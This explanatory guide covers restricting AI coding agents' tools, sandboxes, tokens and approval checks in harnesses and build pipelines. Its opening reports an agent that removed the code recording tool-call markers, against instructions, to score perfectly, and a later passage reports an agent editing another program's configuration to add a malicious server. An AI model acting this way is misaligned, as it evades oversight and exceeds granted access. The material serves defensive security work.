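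In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues reported that an agent had disabled a check on itself. They wanted to stop agents from hallucinating tool use, where the model writes out a tool call and an invented result as text without calling the tool. To detect this, the agent's code recorded special markers whenever it actually called a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the scoring program flagged an imitated tool call.

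One agent got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent. It had removed the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the scoring program found nothing to penalize even though the hallucinations continued. Another agent scored 1.67 by making real improvements, without tampering.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, because the agents cheated this way more often when they could see the functions. But the markers came from code that the agents were allowed to edit, so the agents could still change half of the check. In Hossain and Mahmud's terms, a gate setting was stored among the capability settings, and only an instruction protected it. For future systems, Zhang and colleagues suggest including a part that the agent can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. Here, recording the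 markers in a separate program outside the agent's code might have been enough.

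## Giving each agent role the fewest tools

When one agent does all the work, its permissions must cover every step, so an agent that needs a shell to run the tests also has that shell while it reads a stranger's bug report. Many harnesses can instead divide the work among subagents, which are helper agents with their own instructions, conversation and tools. Each subagent then needs only the tools for its part of the work.

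*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes Rel(AI)Build, a system that assigns tools by role. A team writes each agent's definition once, and Rel(AI)Build checks it and translates it into the formats of seven existing harnesses and editors, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

### Five tiers of access

Every agent belongs to one of five tiers, and each tier has an allowlist of tools.

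| Tier | Purpose | What its tools can do with files | Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readonly` | Exploring and reviewing code | Read and search | No |
| `scribe` | Scanning and documentation | Read, and write in declared directories | No |
| `operations` | Git, builds and deployment | Read, write and edit | Yes |
| `specialist` | Coding and analysis | Read, write and edit | Yes |
| `orchestrator` | Coordinating other agents | Anything | Yes |

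The biggest step is from `scribe` to `operations`, because `operations` gives the agent a shell. No tier combines a shell with read-only file access, which is realistic because an ordinary shell can write files.

The path check applies only to `scribe` agents. It simplifies the path, rejects it if it still leads up into a parent directory, and then requires it to start with one of the agent's declared directories. The same check would do little to restrict the three higher tiers, because they have a shell.

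### Refusing a bad definition before the agent runs

Rel(AI)Build checks an agent's tier when it installs or translates the agent's definition. If a `readonly` or `scribe` agent lists a shell tool, translation stops with an error and the harness never receives the definition. Installation also stops if the definition no longer matches its recorded fingerprint or contains text that looks like a password or key.

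According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the `tools` field in a Claude Code subagent's definition is an allowlist, but a subagent without this field inherits every tool available to subagents. Claude Code also ignores field names it doesn't recognize, without reporting an error in the session. A developer who misspells `tools` can therefore give a shell to a subagent meant to be read-only. Recent versions record the misspelling in a debug log, but only if someone switches the log on.

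A check at installation guarantees only that the definition stays within its tier's limits, and the harness still has to enforce it. Madatha reports that Claude Code enforces the tool list, while Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro have little or no enforcement at this level. In those four, a `readonly` agent might still have a shell, so a team that uses Codex should rely on Codex's read-only permission profile instead. The `scribe` tier's directories need the same caution, because Rel(AI)Build's guarantee covers the paths in the definition, not each write the agent later makes.

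### What the Git agent is told and what the harness blocks

One of the `operations` agents, `git-ops`, handles Git and has shell access. Its system prompt forbids it from changing Git's configuration or hooks and requires it to run branch commands one at a time. Madatha calls these rules "hard constraints", but they work only if the model follows them, and similar written prohibitions failed in some of Hossain and Mahmud's tests.

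Rel(AI)Build also has a blocklist of text patterns that applies to every tier, including `orchestrator`. The patterns come from known attacks on software supply chains and cover, for example, piping a download straight into a shell and writing to places from which the system starts programs automatically. During installation, Rel(AI)Build copies a scanning script into the project and connects it to the harness's hooks. In Claude Code, the script checks file content before each write and each shell command before it runs. In Cursor, it checks shell commands and fails closed.

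The two sets of rules overlap only partly:

| Action by the Git agent | Forbidden in the prompt | Blocked by the published patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Changing where Git looks for hooks | Yes | Yes |
| Editing `.git/config` directly | Yes | Yes |
| Joining branch commands on one line | Yes | No |
| Applying a patch, doing a hard reset or starting an interpreter | No | No |

The last row makes sense for a list designed to stop attackers, but it leaves the agent most likely to run a hard reset with no rule against it. A team worried about accidents has to add one. The scanning script is also inside the project, so it needs the same protection from the agent as the settings files.

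After a subagent has written files, the orchestrator runs a second scan, which checks the lines added in the Git diff. The work can't move to its next phase until the scan finds no problems. This scan catches a problem only after the files are written, and it would miss a deleted test because it checks only added lines.

Madatha tested these mechanisms on 237 agent definitions, all of which translated without errors. Rel(AI)Build then caught all 10 altered files, all 15 definitions with too many tools and all 20 commands or paths written to match the blocklist. Madatha says these results don't show how well the checks work in the field, since the test cases were built to trigger them. Madatha also describes one software project built with the system, but doesn't compare it with the work of developers who didn't use the system.

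### A bug fix divided among three agents

Suppose an online shop's JavaScript code calculates discounts incorrectly, and the fault is somewhere in `src/pricing`. A developer using Claude Code could divide the fix among three subagents:

1. The reader looks for the cause. It has the `Read`, `Grep` and `Glob` tools.
2. The writer makes the change. It has `Read`, `Edit` and `Write`, and a hook in its definition refuses any path outside `src/pricing`. The hook is necessary because permission rules in the settings apply to the main agent and all its subagents alike.
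3. The test runner runs `npm test` and reports the result. It has `Bash` and `Read`, much like Anthropic's own example of a subagent that runs tests.

Without further rules or a sandbox, and once any approval prompts are out of the way, the three can do the following:

| Action | Reader | Writer | Test runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change files | No | In `src/pricing` | Wherever the user can |
| Apply a patch with Git | No | No | Yes |
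| Do a hard reset | No | No | Yes |
| Start an interpreter | No | No | Yes |

The reader agent can still do harm indirectly, by including in its summary a password it found or an instruction someone planted in the bug report.

The test runner has by far the widest access, even though its job is only to report. The developer can narrow that access by running the subagent in `dontAsk` mode with an allow rule for `npm test *`. The harness would then refuse a hard reset or a Python command, because no rule approves them in advance.

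But the tests load the pricing code, so even if the writer can't edit the tests, running them runs whatever code the writer has just put there, with the user's full rights. If the tests are in `src/pricing` too, since many JavaScript projects keep tests beside the code, the writer can also change what counts as passing. In effect, the writer and the test runner together can do anything the user can, although the writer has no shell and the test runner has no edit tool.

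Dividing the roles still helps because the reader, which sees the most text from strangers, can't run anything. A planted instruction would have to make it into the reader's summary and lead the writer to add harmful code before the test runner could execute it. That makes an attack less likely to succeed, but doesn't rule it out. The developer can remove most of the remaining risk by running the tests in a sandbox that has no network access and lets them write only to a results directory. The developer can also read the writer's changes before the tests run, which works for a ten-line fix but soon becomes tedious for larger changes.

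Uncommitted work needs separate protection. Claude Code can give a subagent a worktree, a second working copy of the repository, and it refuses shell commands that redirect Git to the main copy. Here it makes more sense to run the whole session in one worktree, so that all three subagents see the same files and a hard reset can't discard the developer's own edits. A separate worktree for the test runner wouldn't work well, because by default it would start from the project's default branch and lack the writer's changes.

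### Subagents that inherit too much

The main agent also needs limits. If it has every tool, it can skip the three subagents and fix the bug itself. If it has no shell but can start any subagent, it can run commands through one that has a shell. Claude Code lets a developer list the subagents that a main agent may start, so this one could have only `Read` and the right to start these three. It could still ask the test runner to run commands, which is another reason to restrict the test runner to `npm test`.

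*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends narrowing authority at every delegation, so that a subagent gets permissions for its task and never more than the agent above it has. It also recommends checking each privileged action when it happens, because a request from another agent doesn't prove that a person authorized it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that subagents may have their own credentials, in which case a short tool list doesn't cover everything they can reach.

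Subagents often get broad access by default. A Claude Code subagent without a tool list inherits a broad set of tools, as described above. In Docker Agent, another harness, a subagent's session inherits the safety mode of the session that started it, according to Docker's documentation. If the user chose `autonomous` mode, which runs nearly everything without asking, the subagents run in it too.

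Even explicit restrictions can leave more access than they seem to. Anthropic's example "safe-researcher" agent has `Read`, `Grep`, `Glob` and `Bash`. It can write files through `Bash`, subject to the session's permission rules and any sandbox, although Anthropic says it can't edit or write files. Docker's example of a read-only agent is much closer to read-only because it denies the shell as well as the two writing tools.

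Claude Code's `disallowedTools` field, which removes tools from a subagent, can remove more than the developer intended. An entry such as `Bash(git reset --hard *)` removes the whole shell tool, not just hard resets, so a test-runner subagent with that entry couldn't run tests. To block only hard resets, the developer has to use a deny rule in the settings, which applies to every agent in the session.

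Role definitions are also settings that an agent might change. Claude Code detects an edited definition within seconds and uses the new version at the next delegation. If the writer agent could edit the definitions directory, it could give the reader agent a shell, so that directory should be read-only to all agents.

### Setting the tools for a whole session

A developer who doesn't want to define roles can choose a smaller set of tools for each session. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* describes two layers of control in Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the terminal:

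- `--available-tools` and `--excluded-tools` determine which tools the model knows about. The first is an allowlist and the second a denylist. If a developer uses both, Copilot CLI ignores the denylist.
- `--allow-tool` and `--deny-tool` determine which calls run without a prompt and which never run. A denial takes priority even when the developer has allowed everything else with `--allow-all`.

Hiding a tool also saves time, because the model doesn't use a turn requesting something that the harness will refuse. In Claude Code, denying a tool by name hides it from the model, whereas denying a pattern leaves the tool visible and refuses only the calls that match.

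GitHub's example of a restricted session combines both layers. It gives the model a shell, an editor and three tools for viewing and searching, and it allows all Git commands except `git push`. GitHub's claim that Copilot then can't reach the internet is too strong, because Copilot still has a shell and some of the permitted Git commands contact other servers. Copilot can also apply patches and do hard resets without asking, since both are Git commands. A developer who copies the example should deny `git reset` and `git apply`, or allow only the Git commands that the session needs.

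An organization may prefer to give every developer the same restrictions. Gore (2026), in *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, built SHarD for this purpose. It is a version of the open-source harness Pi that installs with one command and includes a sandbox, a scanner for add-on skills and a list of two denied commands, `rm` and `rmdir`, which delete files and directories. SHarD checks each shell command against the list before running it. Gore notes that a determined agent can get around this check because it happens in the harness and not in the kernel, so the sandbox is the stronger control.

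Only two of Gore's 23 tests concerned denied commands. One asked the agent to create a file, which should succeed, and the other asked it to delete the file, which should fail. SHarD scored 100% and Pi without the added controls scored 50%, so the improvement comes from a single blocked deletion and is smaller than it looks. A similar restriction raised Claude Code's score from 50% to 100% but made no difference in Codex, which Gore attributes to differences between the two harnesses' permission systems.

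Gore also asked Pi, running without the added controls, to connect to a malicious Model Context Protocol server. Pi has no built-in support for these servers, so the agent searched the disk, found a copy of Claude Code and added the server to that program's configuration. Leaving out a tool did little to limit the agent while it could still write to the rest of the disk.

### What narrower tool sets cost

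A narrow role will sometimes block legitimate work. If the discount bug turns out to need a change in `src/checkout`, the writer has to stop and report back, and someone has to widen its limits or assign the change to another agent. The writer also can't run the tests, so it has to hand each attempt to the test runner.

The best available measurements suggest that removing tools does little harm as long as the agent can still run code. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex with three sets of tools: the default set, a shell without editing tools, and a single tool that runs Python and shell code. Each agent attempted 93 computing tasks and 100 bug fixes from SWE-bench three times with each set. Pass rates differed by less than three percentage points between sets.

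Costs varied more. Compared with the cheaper of the other two tool sets, the single tool cut Claude Code's costs by 24.6% on the computing tasks and Codex's by 19.9% on the bug fixes. Claude Code's bug fixes cost 14.4% more, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. Yang and colleagues trace most of this gap to tasks the agent usually failed with at least one of the tool sets. On tasks it usually solved with all three, the gap was only 4.1%. Claude Code also had to write a small program for every edit, which made its output longer, especially for large changes.

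These results are reassuring about success rates but not about safety. Without the editing tools, the agents changed the code through the shell. An agent whose only tool runs any code has the shortest possible tool list but almost all the access of the full set. Yang and colleagues therefore measured the effect of having fewer tools, not of having less access. Their experiment can't show how often a bug fix would fail if the writer had no shell, which is the drawback that matters most for the three-agent example.

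Enforcement also depends heavily on the harness. Codex had no option to switch off its `apply_patch` tool, so Yang and colleagues could only tell the model not to use it. In the logs they checked, the model used the tool 7 times when it had the shell and 4 times when it had the single code tool, compared with 344 times without the instruction. The instruction probably worked because the model had another easy way to edit files. A model would be much less certain to comply if the forbidden tool were the only way to finish the task.

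A model may also choose an allowed tool that is more powerful than it needs. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that labelling each tool with its level of privilege reduced this in every model that did it often enough to measure. Adding unrelated text to the tool descriptions didn't help, and the labels worked better when combined with an instruction to use the least privilege. Labels are easy to add, but after a failure the model may ignore them to finish the task.

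The remaining drawback is the configuration work. The three-agent example needs three definitions, a hook, an allow rule and a sandbox, and a team that uses several harnesses needs versions for each. Combining controls also takes work. Gore had to allow an extra monitoring domain before Claude Code could connect from inside the sandbox, and never got the sandbox's domain filter to work with Codex because the filter conflicted with Codex's own proxy.

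Few teams seem to do this. Madatha examined 6,145 agent configuration files in public repositories and found declared permissions in only 31 of them, or 0.5%. In the same sample, a third of the files that define automated GitHub workflows declared permissions. The comparison is rough, because the search program was unreliable and the sample included instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md`, where nobody would expect a tool list. For a small team, it's probably best to start with one read-only role for anything that handles text from strangers, and to sandbox the test command before dividing the work further.

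## How GitLab and GitHub limit agents in build pipelines

A build pipeline is a series of automated jobs that test, package or release code on a server. GitLab and GitHub both let agents run in these jobs, often with nobody there to answer an approval prompt, so whoever configures the job has to decide in advance what the agent may do. According to GitLab's *Allow network configuration for Remote Execution Agent*, users control what an ordinary pipeline job executes but can't control what an agent executes, because the agent's behaviour varies from run to run.

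Mistakes also have different consequences in a pipeline. The agent works on a temporary copy of the repository, so a hard reset can't discard a developer's uncommitted edits. But the job may hold a token, a credential that authorizes certain actions on the server. If the token allows it, the agent can change the team's shared copy of the code.

### GitLab's baseline

On GitLab's Duo Agent Platform, agents work in flows. A flow started from GitLab's website runs as a job on a runner, a machine that carries out pipeline jobs. The job starts a container from an image, which is a ready-made file system with the necessary programs, and runs any setup commands the project has configured. It then tries to create a sandbox with Anthropic Sandbox Runtime (SRT) and start GitLab's harness inside it.

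GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, as it stood in December 2026, gives these defaults:

| Access | Default in the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Network | Only the job's own machine, the Docker host, the GitLab server and the service that connects the harness to the model |
| Writing | Only the working directory and `/tmp`, with the sandbox's own settings protected |
| Reading | The login keys in `~/.ssh` are off limits |

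A project can't remove any of the four network destinations. Whether it can add others depends on the group that owns it. In flexible mode, GitLab combines the project's list of allowed domains with the group's list. In strict mode, GitLab ignores the project's additions but still applies the project's denials. GitLab also offers a long list of recommended domains, mostly package registries and code hosts. The list is off by default because an agent could send data out through those sites.

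GitLab's file rules resemble those of Codex, except that Codex makes `.git` read-only. GitLab's sandbox lets an agent access Git's configuration and write anywhere in the working directory, so the agent can probably apply patches, do hard resets and run Python scripts there. This is reasonable for a copy that nobody else uses, but it means the sandbox does little to protect the agent's own unfinished work.

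### Settings that apply only after merging

A project adds to the baseline in a file called `agent-config.yml`. GitLab reads this file only from the default branch, usually `main`, even when the flow runs from another branch. If an agent adds a domain to the file on its own branch, the change has no effect until someone merges it.

This protects the settings without making the file read-only. The agent can propose a change, and a person can review it with the rest of the code. The protection depends on the rules for merging. GitLab's *Security considerations for flow execution* recommends blocking direct pushes to the default branch and requiring named reviewers to approve changes to this file.

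Reviewers should check the setup commands most carefully, because these run before the sandbox starts. They run with the credentials of the user who triggered the flow, not the person who wrote them, and can read that user's access token. Even a one-line change, once merged, can therefore affect everyone who later starts a flow in the project.

### When the sandbox fails to start

The sandbox works only if the image includes SRT and the job can create user and mount namespaces, the Linux features that give a process its own view of user accounts and files. Without them, GitLab's default is to fail open:

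1. The job finds that it can't create the sandbox.
2. It writes a warning to its log, such as "SRT found but can't create sandbox (insufficient privileges), running command directly without sandbox".
3. It starts the flow anyway.
4. The network rules no longer apply, so the agent can reach any address the runner can reach. The sandbox's limits on files are gone as well.

The flow may then finish its task and report success. The only sign of trouble is a line in the job log, which few people read when a job succeeds. GitLab says the fallback keeps flows running while alerting users to the problem. Keeping flows running is a sensible priority for a tool that formats documentation, but not for an agent that reads bug reports from strangers.

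Several ordinary configurations can cause this failure. GitLab's *Configure flow execution* mentions runners whose administrators have set the user namespace limit to zero, and security profiles that block the creation of user namespaces. A custom image may also lack SRT or a program that SRT depends on.

If the sandbox fails to start, administrators can try running the container in privileged mode, but this doesn't guarantee that the sandbox will start. A privileged container is also less isolated from the runner, so if the sandbox still fails, the agent runs with more access to the machine than it would in an ordinary container. GitLab's hardened image avoids this risk because it runs as an ordinary user and needs no extra rights on the host, though the host must allow such users to create namespaces.

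### Refusing to run without it

GitLab 19.6 added an option called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", which makes the job fail instead of continuing without protection. The owner of a top-level group can set it for every project in the group, and an administrator can set it for a whole GitLab server, but individual projects can't switch it off.

The option makes GitLab fail closed when a runner is misconfigured, which is probably the most common cause of an unprotected run. It can't guarantee isolation for a project with a custom image or setup commands. GitLab says this is because the check looks for the `srt` program inside the job, and such a project controls which program the job finds under that name. The check isn't tamper-proof by Anderson's standard, because part of it is in the environment it is supposed to check.

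This exception covers a lot of projects, since many need setup commands to install their dependencies. For these projects, it's also worth following GitLab's advice for unsandboxed jobs and limiting outgoing traffic with a firewall on the runner, or with the equivalent rules in Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. A limit outside the container still works if the program inside it is missing or isn't the program it appears to be. But it restricts only the network, not what the agent does with files.

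### Testing whether the limits are in force

A settings file lists the intended limits, but the failure above shows that a job can run without applying them. GitLab therefore published Sandbox Probe, a flow that tests its own sandbox and posts the evidence.

The agent only runs two fixed scripts and copies their output into a comment on an issue. One script lists the expected and actual result of each check, and the other prints the raw output of the commands. This is much better than asking the agent what it can access, because Hossain and Mahmud found that a model's description of its own settings can be wrong.

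The first line of the report shows whether the sandbox is active. The sandbox counts as active only if its settings exist and a write outside the permitted directories fails. If the line reads "NOT ACTIVE", the other results are not from a sandboxed run. The 14 checks cover the settings, writes to permitted and protected paths, and network requests. GitLab's default image runs as root, the account with full rights, so a failed write points to the sandbox rather than ordinary file permissions.

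For the network checks, the project allowed `example.com`, denied `pypi.org` and switched on the recommended domains. The probe tried each domain in three ways:

| Domain | Flexible mode | Strict mode | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gitlab.com` | Allowed | Allowed | It is part of the baseline |
| `registry.npmjs.org` | Allowed | Allowed | It is a recommended domain |
| `pypi.org` | Blocked | Blocked | The project denies it, which overrides the recommendation |
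| `example.com` | Allowed | Blocked | Strict mode ignores the project's allowlist |
| `httpbin.org` | Blocked | Blocked | It is on no list |

All 14 checks gave the expected result in both modes on 16 October 2026, and again in flexible mode on 17 November. Without `httpbin.org` as a control, a sandbox that blocked only denied domains would have produced the same results in flexible mode.

The probe can't test the block on `~/.ssh`, because the default image has no such directory. It also doesn't test traffic to the job's own machine or to private networks, which doesn't pass through the sandbox's proxy. The proxy gives the same message for every blocked domain, so anyone who wants to know which rule applied has to check the settings.

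A passing result applies only to the configuration and runner tested. The published probe uses neither a custom image nor setup commands, so a team that uses either should add it to its own copy. It also makes sense to repeat the test after any change to the runners, since a system update could bring back the unprotected fallback.

### Tokens inside the sandbox

Even when every check passes, the agent can read the flow's GitLab tokens inside the sandbox, because it needs them for Git operations. It can also always reach the GitLab server. The sandbox therefore can't prevent an unwanted change to the shared repository if the tokens permit that change.

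GitLab also limits the token through what it calls composite identity, which allows an action only if both the agent and the user who started it have permission. But the user may be a senior maintainer with broad rights, so the server's rules on protected branches still matter. GitLab also revokes the flow's access token when the work is finished, so a leaked token is useful for less time.

### GitHub's separate job for writing

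GitHub Agentic Workflows keeps write access away from the agent altogether. Suppose a team wants an agent to correct outdated documentation every night. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a process that would go like this:

1. The agent runs in a job whose token can read the repository but not change it. A firewall limits its network access to an allowlist.
2. The agent edits its temporary copy and asks for a pull request, which is a proposed change for others to review. GitHub saves the request and the patch as files without carrying out the request.
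3. A second job examines these files for leaked passwords, malicious code and actions outside the task. This job can't write to the repository either, and if it finds a problem, the workflow stops.
4. A third job, whose token has the permissions needed to create a pull request, creates it.

Each kind of request has its own permissions. A job that adds a comment gets a token for issues and can't change the code. The team can also limit the number of pull requests and restrict pushes to pull requests with certain labels. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, file protection is enforced by default, so a documentation patch that also touches a protected file gets extra scrutiny.

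This leaves only one way to write to the shared repository, without making the shell read-only, as FailureMem does. GitHub's agent can run commands that write to its own copy, but those commands don't change the repository on the server.

The check in step 3 is much less reliable than the separation of tokens. By default, it uses another agent with the same AI engine and a prompt about security. Text that misleads the first agent could also mislead the second, so the check only makes a harmful patch less likely to get through. If it misses one, a person can still reject the resulting pull request.

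GitHub says that even a fully compromised agent can't directly modify the repository. That holds as long as the containers and the machine's kernel keep the jobs apart and nobody has given the agent a broader token. GitHub lets teams grant write permissions directly, but it treats this as a separate trust boundary, and teams that do it lose the main benefit of the design.

### GitHub's hosted coding agent

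Copilot cloud agent, which GitHub hosts, can push code to only one branch. If a user asks for help on an existing pull request, the agent pushes to that pull request's branch. Otherwise, GitHub creates a new branch whose name starts with `copilot/`. According to GitHub, the agent can only perform simple pushes and can't run `git push` or other Git commands directly.

A person has to review and merge the agent's pull requests. The agent can't approve them, and neither can the user who asked for the work. Without this last rule, a developer could use the agent to get around a requirement that somebody else approve the code.

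By default, GitHub also doesn't run the pipeline jobs that test the agent's code until someone with write access has reviewed the code and clicked a button. These jobs run the agent's code and may hold credentials that the agent doesn't have. Requiring review first reduces the risk from code that does harm only when someone else runs it, a problem that Codex's sandbox doesn't solve.

Agentic Workflows has a similar restriction, but its purpose is to prevent jobs from triggering one another endlessly. GitHub doesn't start the usual tests on pull requests that these workflows create, so reviewers may see a change with no test results. GitHub's *Triggering CI* explains how to start the tests with an additional token that can write to the repository's contents. Teams that add this token should restrict it to the repositories that need it and check what credentials the tests will have.

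### Why a token's limits don't depend on wording

Suppose an agent tries to remove last week's commits from `main`. A hard reset removes them only from the agent's temporary copy. To remove them from the shared branch, the agent has to send the server a request with its token.

When the server receives a request to change `main`, it checks whether the token's owner has that right. It rejects the request if the token is read-only or limited to another branch. The server doesn't receive the command that produced the request, so, unlike a deny rule, this check works the same way whether the request came from Git, a Python script or a program the agent has just written.

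Branch limits are less precise than a person's judgement. An agent allowed to push to one branch can fill it with bad code, and a read-only token still lets the agent read everything the token covers. If a token's permissions were too broad, the server would accept a deletion as well as a spelling correction.

Each limit also applies to only one token, so a read-only repository token does not restrict a cloud service credential held by the same job. Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com* says that the hosted agent receives no pipeline secrets unless someone adds them to its own environment. GitLab lets projects give a flow identity tokens for outside services, and recommends that each token work with as few services as possible. A team should list every credential in the job and what each one can change before letting an agent run unattended.

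## Do people stop dangerous commands when asked?

Claude Code's Manual mode relies on a developer being there to answer approval prompts, which a pipeline job usually lacks. The harness checks its deny, ask and allow rules in that order, and asks the user about most commands that no rule covers, including a hard reset in a form that the deny rule doesn't match. A gap in the rules causes only a short delay if the user reads every prompt carefully, but if the user approves everything, the ask rules do nothing and only the denylist still protects the files.

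### One dangerous prompt per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how people answer approval prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that the study evaluated them, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving it did no damage. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated check, judged the same commands.

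The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode stopped 937 (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so adding human approval to the automated check would have made almost no difference in this experiment. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

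### How well the result applies to real work

The testers had less to lose than most developers, because they weren't working on their own projects and could correctly assume that nothing in the test environment mattered. A developer with an afternoon of uncommitted edits in the directory would presumably check commands more carefully. But people often take more care than usual when they know they are being evaluated, so the testers could have been either more or less careful than developers normally are.

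Anthropic calls the commands "clearly dangerous" but doesn't list them, so readers can't tell whether they included a hard reset or how much a tester had to know to see the danger. A destructive command unrelated to the task is also an easy case for a classifier that compares each action with the user's request.

The post also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode refused during the study. A check that refused every command would have scored 100%. The closest figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reports that an earlier version refused 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by employees. With a rate that low, the 89% probably doesn't come from refusing commands indiscriminately.

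Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between people who saw it at different points, not a change in the same people as they tired. Those who had answered fifty prompts may also have been the fastest to click.

Finally, Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. Its staff told Willison that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. The result would be more convincing if someone independent repeated the test with developers working on their own code. Still, the choice of testers alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points. The finding that people miss most of these commands is much more certain than the exact figure of 13.6%.

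### What people do in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which had earlier reported 93%. This rate alone reveals little about whether users stop dangerous commands, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves an even larger share of the requests it gets. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which is more informative, though they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design rather than because it's dangerous.

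Users also write rules to avoid the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created an allow rule for the shell. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which give almost the same access. A quarter of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode. Many users therefore never see a prompt about an interpreter.

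*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from outside the companies, in a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Careful code review can't make up for this, because a command that reads a password or deletes an untracked file may leave no trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, so a warning or a training course may not help much. The results are self-reported, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that the sample is representative.

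Fatigue is a likely cause. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reviews research on browser warnings, which found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it.

Some prompts also give users too little information to judge a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` shows the script's name but not what the script does, so even an attentive person can approve a harmful command.

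Automated reviewers have the same difficulty if they see only the command. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which deletes build files and recompiles the project. The project's build file determines what the command deletes. The experiments paired dangerous tasks with safe ones that had the same request and command but ran a harmless tool. Reviewers that relied on text blocked both versions alike. Predicting the command's effects reduced harm but not false refusals, while using observed effects reduced both.

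### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, a second model reviews actions instead of the user. According to Anthropic, Claude Code has started interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in this mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, unless a setting says otherwise. A tool call goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the permission rules. A deny rule blocks the call, and an ask rule such as the one for `git clean` still prompts the user. An allow rule normally approves the call, but not if it writes to a protected path.
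2. If no rule decides, Claude Code approves read-only actions and file edits in the working directory, again except for protected paths. The first time the agent reads a file outside the working directories, the user gets a prompt.
3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier approves the action, it runs. If not, the agent gets a reason and can look for a safer way to continue.
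5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. In an unattended run with nobody to ask, the action simply doesn't run and the agent carries on.

If the classifier fails to give a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action, so this part fails closed.

Anthropic describes the original classifier as having two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about the action, but only if the first flagged it. On real traffic, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second reduced this to 0.4%.

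Step 1 would defeat the purpose if a rule for Python approved every Python program before the classifier saw it. Auto mode therefore suspends some broad allow rules:

- rules for the whole `Bash` or `PowerShell` tool
- wildcard rules for interpreters, such as `Bash(python*)`
- rules for package managers' run commands, which start scripts defined in the project
- rules for the `Agent` tool, which starts subagents, and for `Monitor`, which runs commands through the shell.

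The rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic concedes that any such list is incomplete. A narrow rule for `npm test` also stays in effect, so the classifier doesn't review that command.

The classifier gets the user's messages, the project's `CLAUDE.md` file and the agent's tool calls, except for read-only lookups. It doesn't get the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. This keeps injected text away from the classifier and prevents the agent from arguing for its own tool calls. In Anthropic's tests, including this material made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. One drawback is that the classifier has less information about a script that was already in the repository than about one the agent wrote during the session.

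For hard resets, Claude Code supplies some of the missing context. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, it runs `git status` and shows the classifier whether there is any. The classifier blocks `git reset --hard` by default, but the user can lift the block by naming the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, a general remark that the agent may force-push doesn't permit a force push, which overwrites a branch's shared history.

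The user can also forbid an action in conversation, and the classifier will block it. But the harness shortens long conversations to fit the model's context, which can remove the prohibition. Anthropic recommends a deny rule if the prohibition has to hold.

### How often auto mode is wrong

Auto mode's error rate depends heavily on the kind of action. Apart from the tester study, Anthropic measured an earlier version on 52 real actions that went beyond what an employee had asked for, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. Apollo Research, a British safety company, later tried synthetic attacks on auto mode. The last row of the table comes from AmPermBench, a benchmark by researchers at HKUST and ETH Zurich, as reported in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

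| Test | Harmful or unauthorized actions that auto mode missed |
|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Apollo's attacks, after Anthropic had improved the classifier | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands in the tester study | 11% |
| Real actions beyond the user's request | 17% |
| AmPermBench | 81% |

The lower rates come from actions that are harmful in almost any context. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined among the real actions, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request hasn't agreed to a force push. The 17% is only about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could easily be half that or nearly double.

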